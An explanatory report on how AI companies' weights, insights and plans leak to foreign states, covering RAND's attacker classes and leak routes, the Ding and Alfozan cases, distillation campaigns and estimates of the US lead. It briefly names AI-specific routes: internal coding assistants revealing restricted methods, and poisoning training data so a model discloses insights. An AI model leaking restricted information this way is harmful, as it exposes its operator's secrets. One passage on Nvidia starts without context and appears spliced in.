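# How leaks to foreign states limit collaboration in AI research

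## What AI companies keep secret and who wants it

The leading American developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their main foreign rivals are Chinese and include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The American companies sell access to their best models over the internet but do not release the models themselves or the methods that produced them.

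Foreign governments want AI companies' secrets, and any researcher, contractor or partner at another firm who learns a secret can pass it on. The risk of leaks therefore limits whom an AI company can hire, what its staff may know and how far it can combine its research with that of others.

The most obvious motive for taking AI companies' work is that copying costs less than research. In September 2026, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The agencies believe this helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones while cutting the cost of research and computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI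 Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that they also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaign, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it. China disputes the whole account, and its embassy in Washington called the accusation an attack on China's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

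Governments also expect AI to matter for military and economic power, and a country short of advanced chips has a further reason to want better methods, which get more out of the chips it has. American officials take the threat of theft seriously. FBI director Kash Patel ranked the protection of AI secrets among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*.

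### The kinds of secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They form one very large digital object, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's permission.

Algorithmic insights are a looser category. The fullest treatment, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, defines them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. Some concern the main training run: the model's design, the training procedure, and how to select and clean data. Others change a model's behaviour at low cost after that run. A third group makes a trained model answer faster or better when people use it. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes textbook knowledge,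 unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

Source code is valuable in itself, but it also records many of the insights that went into it, so a thief who copies a repository may get the method along with the program. Companies also hold training data and customer data. Google's threat-intelligence group, which CNN cites in the same article, says hackers also go after quotas of cloud computing power, meaning a company's right to use a certain amount of someone else's machines.

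AI companies also keep their plans secret, including their negotiations with governments and other firms, which research they will fund and when they will release a model. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that an engineer had been charged in San Francisco with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken conversations. Prosecutors wrote that meetings in the executive conference room involved often covered proprietary research, technical progress, strategic decisions, dealings with governments and commercial relationships, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, as The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported. The charge concerns recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign state.

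OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer arrested over a hidden recording device had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket*. That is reassuring, but the statement does not cover what people say aloud, which is all a microphone can pick up, and much of the most valuable knowledge in AI is short enough to share in conversation.

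### Weights and insights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not its insights, because employees need them to do their work. A single training method may be in code on a dozen laptops, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memories of thirty researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible.

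Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately without doing any research, but has only that one model, which will become outdated. A stolen insight doesn't provide a working model, but the thief can use it to improve the next model they build and later ones too. For this reason, the RAND team regards certain insights as more strategically valuable than any single model.

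Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to threefold. Developers also increased the computing power behind their largest training runs about fivefold a year. Together, these gains increased the leading companies' effective computing power more than tenfold a year. Algorithms supplied a large part of that growth, and unlike computing hardware, they can be carried out of a company in an employee's memory.

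### Six properties of an insight

Some insights leak much more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it.

The transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are examples of ideas that a company might now wish to hide, although researchers published both openly in 2017. The transformer is the model design behind modern language models. It uses a mechanism called self-attention to relate all the words in a passage to one another at the same time, whereas earlier designs worked through a text one word after another. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. RLHF is a way of making a trained model more helpful. People compare pairs of the model's answers,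 a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is then trained further to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

An insight's size matters most to how easily it can leak. Some insights are whole training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Others, like the core of the transformer, take a few sentences, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The idea of RLHF fits in a paragraph, but a version that trains stably depends on choices of algorithm and on tooling that take longer to convey.

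Access means the number of people who need the insight for their jobs. A small team may be able to keep a tuning trick to itself, but the engineers who write the training code and those who run the finished system all need to know a new model design, and a foreign service could approach any of them. The medium determines how the service could obtain the insight. If a training recipe exists as code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge, the service could break into the network, steal papers or draw a developer into friendly conversation, so securing the code alone still leaves the documents and the developers exposed.

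Observability is how much outsiders can work out without stealing anything. They can infer parts of a model's design from its test results, its outputs and the speed of its replies. Anyone who used an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers, could see that the concept existed and start trying to reproduce it. There is little point in spending heavily to protect something that outsiders can learn from the product as soon as it is released. A subtle change to the training procedure, however, may leave no visible trace.

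An insight is transferable if it works across many kinds of model, hardware and task. The transformer and RLHF are both highly transferable, since the transformer has spread well beyond text and RLHF can improve almost any language model. An insight's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Some insights stay valuable for only a few weeks. The transformer is nine years old and language models still build on it, but it might have stayed secret for a much shorter time, because other groups were working on related problems.

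RAND's team found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so size can't be relied on to protect the most valuable insights. This is a judgement based on a literature scan and consultations with 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025; the team did not try to quantify the damage that the theft of any particular insight would cause. Still, the transformer shows that a tiny idea can be enormously valuable, and a company that guards only a few obviously valuable insights will fail to protect the next one.

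### What a thief needs besides the secret

In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto said that someone who steals a chip manufacturer's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that others can reuse quickly. He is right that an AI thief doesn't need a factory, but a stolen recipe for training a large model is still of little use without the computing power to carry it out, suitable data and engineers who can make it work.

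In early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, and public reports suggested that the company had used about a tenth as much computing power and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take this as evidence that good algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. But the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's methods made better use of that hardware, but a group with the same methods and no hardware would not have produced comparable models.

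A thief needs the fewest resources to use techniques that are applied after the main training run. Fine-tuning a model, or building software that lets it use tools and check its own work, costs little, and a small team can apply such methods to a base model that anyone may download. A thief with few resources can also sell stolen secrets to someone with more. But only rival AI companies, and states with access to large computing facilities, could profit directly from secrets that are expensive to use. For example, in August 2025 xAI sued a former researcher whom it accused of taking secrets to OpenAI. xAI, which had good reason to give a high figure, claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

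### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a secret needs depends on who is trying to get it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an earlier RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes by the effort they can put into a single operation. RAND's study of insights uses the same classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
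| 1 | One person with limited security skills | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
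| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Class 4 attackers have advantages over class 3 attackers beyond a larger budget. They include specialists in recruiting people and in physical break-ins, and they have state powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. They reserve class 5 operations for the handful of targets they want most.

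RAND puts insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who pass on secrets, in class 3 with criminal syndicates, because defending against either takes a similar investment. The grouping is somewhat awkward because an employee with a grudge has no team and almost no budget, though he also doesn't need to break in. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted, however, has the resources of class 4 or 5.

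RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level of the same number, so level 1 should stop class 1, level 2 should stop class 2, and so on. Weights and insights have separate scales, so a company that thinks spies are mainly after its weights might hold them at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Each level builds on the one below, and the demands grow from ordinary good practice to measures that would change how a research organisation works. RAND is more cautious about level 5 than about the others. It says that systems at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers in question, or most of them, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of a level 5 system.

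### Why collaboration is the difficulty

Research goes faster when people share what they know. An insight that only three people understand improves nothing until they tell the engineers who will implement it, and those engineers often find a flaw in it or the next improvement. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight.

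The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret well enough to pass it on. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, a rate invented for illustration, and acted independently, the chance of at least one leak that year among n people would be 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 5% for 50 people and 39% for 500. Real people are not equally risky or independent of one another, and a company can lower the risk by choosing carefully whom it tells. It can't eliminate the risk, however, and a single leak is enough to give away an insight that can be explained in one conversation.

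The problem is worst with pooling, which means combining the staff, methods or computing power of separate organisations in one research effort. If two companies, each with 500 staff who know its secrets, shared everything with each other, the chance of a leak in the example would rise from 39% to 63%. Each company would also be trusting its secrets to 500 people it had not hired or vetted.

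## How secrets leave AI companies

In the best-documented leak from an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential designs that the company had given him access to. A jury convicted him. Most other known cases have weaker evidence, such as a charge that no jury has heard, a lawsuit, a company's accusation against a competitor, or what officials have told reporters. Even when someone clearly took a secret, it is often unclear whether they took it for a foreign state.

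### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large AI models, including its own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Press reports give other totals, such as more than 500 files in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and about 14,000 pages in Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

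The department's list includes no model weights or recipe for training a model. Ding took plans for the computing facility, and whoever received them would still have had to obtain the chips and build it.

Two Chinese companies stood to gain. Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young company that Mint names as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding another, Zhisuan, with himself as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his identity card to make him appear to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

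In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. To prove that charge, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not presented enough evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, but the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

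Prosecutors had some evidence that Ding wanted to serve the state. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But Chhabria's ruling, which Mint quotes, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, months before he applied. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

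On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too low for the offence. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) put the number of sanctioned entities at five. The sanctions are an executive branch decision and do not restore the espionage convictions.

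According to Infobae, Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the same documents, and that nobody had shown he used them commercially. The jury rejected this defence. If the claim about access is accurate, it reflects poorly on Google's security, because anyone who could open those documents could have copied them.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, over the hidden recorder there. The charge is much narrower than what prosecutors have since told the court, so his case is easy to overstate.

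OpenAI staff found the recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and the company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. On 5 October, they filmed him entering the room and checking the place where the recorder had been. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reported that security staff found a second, similar device later that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reported that investigators did not specify whether this second device held any recordings.

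A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October on a charge of illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. National Herald reported that the complaint did not show that the Saudi government had directed or joined in the recording, and that the authorities had not publicly shown that any information reached a foreign government.

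In October, prosecutors arguing that he should stay in jail until his trial told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to come home and join an AI initiative there. They said he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested, CBS News reported. The job offer doesn't show that anyone told him to spy, and prosecutors had not yet said why he might have wanted the recordings, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

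In November, prosecutors said investigators had found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop and phone, including dozens of meetings and at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which drew on the Financial Times. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reported that many of the recordings involved what prosecutors called possible trade secrets, and that he had uploaded some of the recordings to an online storage service. He had also photographed a confidential document about a partnership with another company. The recordings were made throughout September, so if prosecutors are right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed.

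Prosecutors also said Alfozan was in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry, including the minister. They said he repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say the government has produced no proof that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. The FBI arrested him three days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, but his lawyers dispute that he was about to flee. They say the family bought the tickets for his parental leave, more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the recorder.

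A magistrate judge kept Alfozan in custody on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond, so he might lose no money by fleeing (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). In November Chhabria, the judge who had thrown out Ding's espionage convictions, doubted whether Alfozan should stay in jail without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget. Alfozan was released on bond later that month (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

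If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, they are direct evidence that Alfozan recorded meetings he had no right to hear. The suggestion that he did so for Saudi Arabia is based on whom he talked to and which meetings interested him. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was regularly present where people from Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia met, so he could have had innocent reasons for his contacts and for his interest in those meetings.

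### Staff who leave

Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and some take files too. Ding downloaded Google's secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. In 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher. The alleged beneficiary was OpenAI, an American competitor. The civil complaint gives only xAI's account.

The lawsuit is still relevant to leaks abroad, because a researcher who can take a method to a competitor in the same city can also take it to another country. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's list of the ways model weights could leak to cover insights as well, and added former employees to it. Their experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit this route. Former employees still know what they learned at the company, but it no longer manages their devices or sees whom they meet.

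### Approaches to individuals

In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. They alleged that he copied data from Google source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two technology companies in China.

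The officials and the board could both be right. Someone close to a chief executive could report on his opinions, his plans and his dealings with politicians without obtaining a chip design. But the board had its own company's reputation at stake, and the officials rely on surveillance that the public has not seen. So far, the public knows of a suspected approach but not of any particular secret that Nvidia lost.

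Approaches like this are hard to recognise because they look like ordinary professional contact. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma cites, said that they rarely begin with a request for secrets. They may start with a business introduction, a drink or a meeting at a conference, and by the time a security officer objects, the target may be too attached to listen. Researchers also find collaborators at conferences and over drinks, so a company that told its staff to avoid such meetings would cut them off from useful ones too.

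Many people who leak secrets by talking don't know they are doing it. Experts RAND consulted worried about employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or conference talks, and no technical control can prevent that.

### Break-ins and suppliers

A foreign service can also try to get into a company's network from outside. OpenAI disclosed that in 2024 a group it calls SweetSpecter, which it suspects is based in China, posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed the company's staff malicious software. If employees had opened it, the group could have captured their screens and extracted data. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations that organisations in China carry out cyberattacks.

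An attacker who can't get into an AI company may be able to get into one of its suppliers. Some suppliers hold the company's information, and others provide equipment or code that the company builds into its systems. RAND's experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because most AI development relies on open-source components that anyone can study and many people can contribute to. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for weak attackers, who would need physical access or contacts in manufacturing. An AI company also has less control over a supplier's staff vetting and network security than over its own.

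### Distillation

Unlike the cases above, distillation requires no access beyond the product that the AI company sells. The copier sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, to produce similar answers. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, and then train the student to earn higher grades. This resembles RLHF, with the teacher's judgement in place of people's preferences.

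In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on examples of how a "teacher" model behaves. These examples can be enough to reproduce some of the teacher's abilities without its weights or the code and data behind them. Distillation is a standard technique and often legitimate, but American companies object to competitors who use it on their models without permission and disguise who they are.

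Three of these companies made such accusations in February 2026, which Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes in arguing for sanctions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions. Google described similar attempts to copy Gemini.

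According to Anthropic, the three developers sought different capabilities. MiniMax, which accounted for over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges, concentrated on writing software and using tools. Moonshot AI was also interested in tool use, and in how Claude reasons through tasks with many steps. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude evaluate answers.

These are claims by companies about their competitors, though the three US agencies that issued the September 2026 warning reached similar conclusions. The direct recipients are Chinese companies, but the Chinese state can benefit later. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that Just Security cites, has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

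China rejects the accusations, and its supporters can reply, as the Just Security article acknowledges, that American companies trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. It is also unclear what law the copying breaks. Whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets is a new legal question, and the article suggests that unauthorised access through fraudulent accounts may be a better basis for prosecution.

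Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much they gained. The number of accounts or exchanges measures their effort, but the value of an exchange depends on what the company asked and how well it used the answer. A few hundred thousand grades on difficult problems might help a model more than millions of routine answers. The gain also depends on which ability the company wants to copy, how it designed the student model, and how well its engineers combine the new data with their own.

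The progress of Chinese models also doesn't show how much distillation helped them, because it has several possible causes. DeepSeek's engineers improved efficiency, as the first section described. A senior US official also said in February that the government believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results.

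### RAND's catalogue of routes

The known cases involve only a few of the ways an insight could leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes in nine categories, most of them taken from RAND's earlier study of model weights.

| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Deceiving staff; using exposed passwords |
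| Undermining access controls | 2 | Defects in the system that checks identities |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Badly configured systems; less secure copies of data |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Copying a model through its outputs; leaks through coding assistants |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery; extortion; seduction; planted job candidates; former employees |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance; eavesdropping; attacks on other devices |
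| Physical access | 9 | Break-ins; removing devices; reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Vendors; equipment; front companies; outside code |

The first four categories, which cover most of what people usually mean by hacking, contain only ten of the 44 routes. To cover insights, RAND's team added six routes that were not in the study of weights. Five of these depend on watching, listening to or talking with people, or on what former employees know. The sixth is corrupting a model's training data so that the finished model reveals insights.

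Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat visual and audio surveillance as a high-priority threat to insights, because people can give away an insight by talking about it. For weights, such surveillance was only a minor step in a larger operation. The group held its workshop more than a year before OpenAI's staff found the recorder.

The 20 experts consistently named human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. They also thought even a lone amateur could use several of the routes, including finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving staff. These routes rely on the defender's mistakes, so they don't require much skill.

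Security staff at leading AI companies raised a newer concern that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Prosecutors claim that Alfozan questioned Codex about meetings, which may be an example of an employee trying something similar, although the published accounts don't say that he obtained anything restricted.

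The ratings are less precise than they look. For each route, the experts answered yes or no on whether an attacker of a given class could use it, and RAND's team combined the answers into a score from one to five. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought the route was feasible, not that spies use it often or that it accounts for many losses. Half of the 20 experts attended the workshop in San Francisco and half contributed separately, and a different group might have ranked the threats differently.

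RAND's team also warns that the catalogue is incomplete and that each route in it is a single technique, while real operations usually combine several. A foreign service might meet a researcher at a conference, learn from him which colleague runs a project, and then try to break into that colleague's laptop, so no one route alone would account for the loss.

### Why the known cases are an undercount

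A company still has its method after someone copies it, so it may not notice the copying. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him 22 months later, even though he had moved the files across Google's own network. A researcher who explains an idea over dinner leaves even less evidence. A foreign company that later releases a model using the same idea may have discovered the idea independently.

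Thefts that are discovered are also likely to be clumsier than those that aren't. OpenAI's staff found the recorder during a routine check, and a judge described Ding's theft as feeble. Thefts from AI companies by the most capable intelligence agencies, if there have been any, are the least likely to end in an arrest.

Companies and governments may also have reasons to keep quiet about a theft they discover. A company that announces a theft worries its customers and investors, and shows other thieves that its defences are weak. OpenAI could present the phishing attempt of 2024 as a success for its security team because the attempt failed. A government that learns of a theft through surveillance may prefer to keep watching rather than reveal its methods in court.

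Nobody knows how large the undercount is. Five known thefts would imply ten in total if half of all thefts came to light, but 100 if only one in 20 did. Both rates are hypothetical, and no available evidence favours one over the other.

Some accusations may also be wrong or exaggerated, particularly claims that a foreign government was behind a theft. Of the people named in these cases, only Ding has faced a jury on such a claim, and the judge overturned the jury's verdict on it.

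## What a leak costs the company that led

A thief who copied everything an AI company knew would catch up with it. The most the company can lose at once is therefore roughly its lead, the time a follower would need to reach where the company is now.

### The size of the lead

Most estimates compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The comparison also gives a rough idea of the American lead over China, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

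The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its scale, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. China's closed models were no further ahead than its open ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which users can reach only over the internet, scored 149, while Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

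For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model can pass it while scoring slightly lower than the leading model. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

The real lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse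 than they should.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills are similar. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

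A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if the leader has just made a big advance. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps AISI has seen since it began testing, and its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not show whether open models will match these two as quickly. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by the two institutes, Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

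This evidence suggests a lead of four to eight months in released models, but nobody outside the companies can measure the lead in unreleased ones.

### What an insight is worth

A lead in methods can be expressed as computing power. If better algorithms make training g times as efficient each year, a rival whose methods are t years out of date needs g^t times as much computing power to get the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, so the rival would need 3^t times as much. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, which would raise this to 6^t.

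| Age of the rival's methods | Computing power needed at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |

Suppose a training run costs the leader $1 billion. At the lower rate, a rival six months behind in methods would have to spend about $1.7 billion to match it, and at the higher rate about $2.4 billion. Stealing the leader's methods would save the rival the difference, on that run and on later ones, until it would have found those methods itself.

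Both rates are uncertain. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing models that also differ in size, data and purpose. The threefold figure also predates reasoning models. The choice of rate matters little over a few months, but after two years the two results differ by a factor of four.

The calculation covers everything a company learned over a period, but a thief may get only one piece of it. If a year's threefold gain came from ten equally useful insights, each would be worth about 12% more computing power (3^(1/10) ≈ 1.12). Real insights are not equally useful, and some, such as RLHF, give a developer something that more computing power would not have provided.

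### What East Germany gained from spying

Nobody has measured how much a country gained by stealing AI secrets. The record for older industries is unusually good, because a database of the information that East Germany's informants sent from abroad happened to survive the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate what East Germany gained from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989.

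The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its arrival date, the informant's code name and keywords for its content. In the working-paper version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to match each piece to an industry. They then calculated total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, for every industry in East and West Germany. They tested whether the productivity gap between the two countries shrank more in industries about which the spies had previously sent more information. The test allowed for each country's own research and for how far behind the eastern industry had been at the start.

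Spy chiefs may have sent their agents to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. To check for this, the economists reran the analysis using only informants who were in place at the start. They also looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. Espionage also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the stolen information helped only East Germany.

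The published study found that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 50%, for example, would have been about 43%. The working paper had measured the effect differently and called it modest overall but much larger in electronics. Two decades of spying slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West, but it still stayed far behind.

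Two of the findings are worrying for AI companies. A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, so a company could lose a great deal in a few leaks. The gains were also largest in industries that were already close to the West German level, so leaks could be especially useful to Chinese AI developers, who are only months behind.

Glitz and Meyersson found that spying also harmed East Germany, because it tended to displace the country's own research, which they measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they discuss, considers the whole programme a failure because the secrecy that spying requires clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, since the productivity gains outweighed the damage in their data.

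"Industrial Espionage and Productivity", a study of East German spying, found no harm to productivity growth in West German industry. But East and West German companies hardly competed for customers, whereas American AI companies sell to much of the world and their Chinese rivals often charge less. In AISI's network-attack test, one full run cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If a leak improved the cheaper models, an American company could lose sales even if its research was unaffected.

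### The argument that leaks would erase the American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter security in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected that if American companies kept their methods secret, they would be years ahead of China by the time anyone built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He thought those secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, a far bigger advantage than that from American chip export controls, which he thought roughly tripled Chinese companies' computing costs.

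Developers were running out of fresh text to train models on, and his second claim was that they were right then inventing the methods that would get them past this limit, such as reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. He thought China would be stuck without these methods, however many chips it had. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

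He also argued that the lead itself helps with safety. If the United States were a year or two ahead, it could pause for several months to check that a dangerous system was under control, but it would have to race if it were only a month or two ahead.

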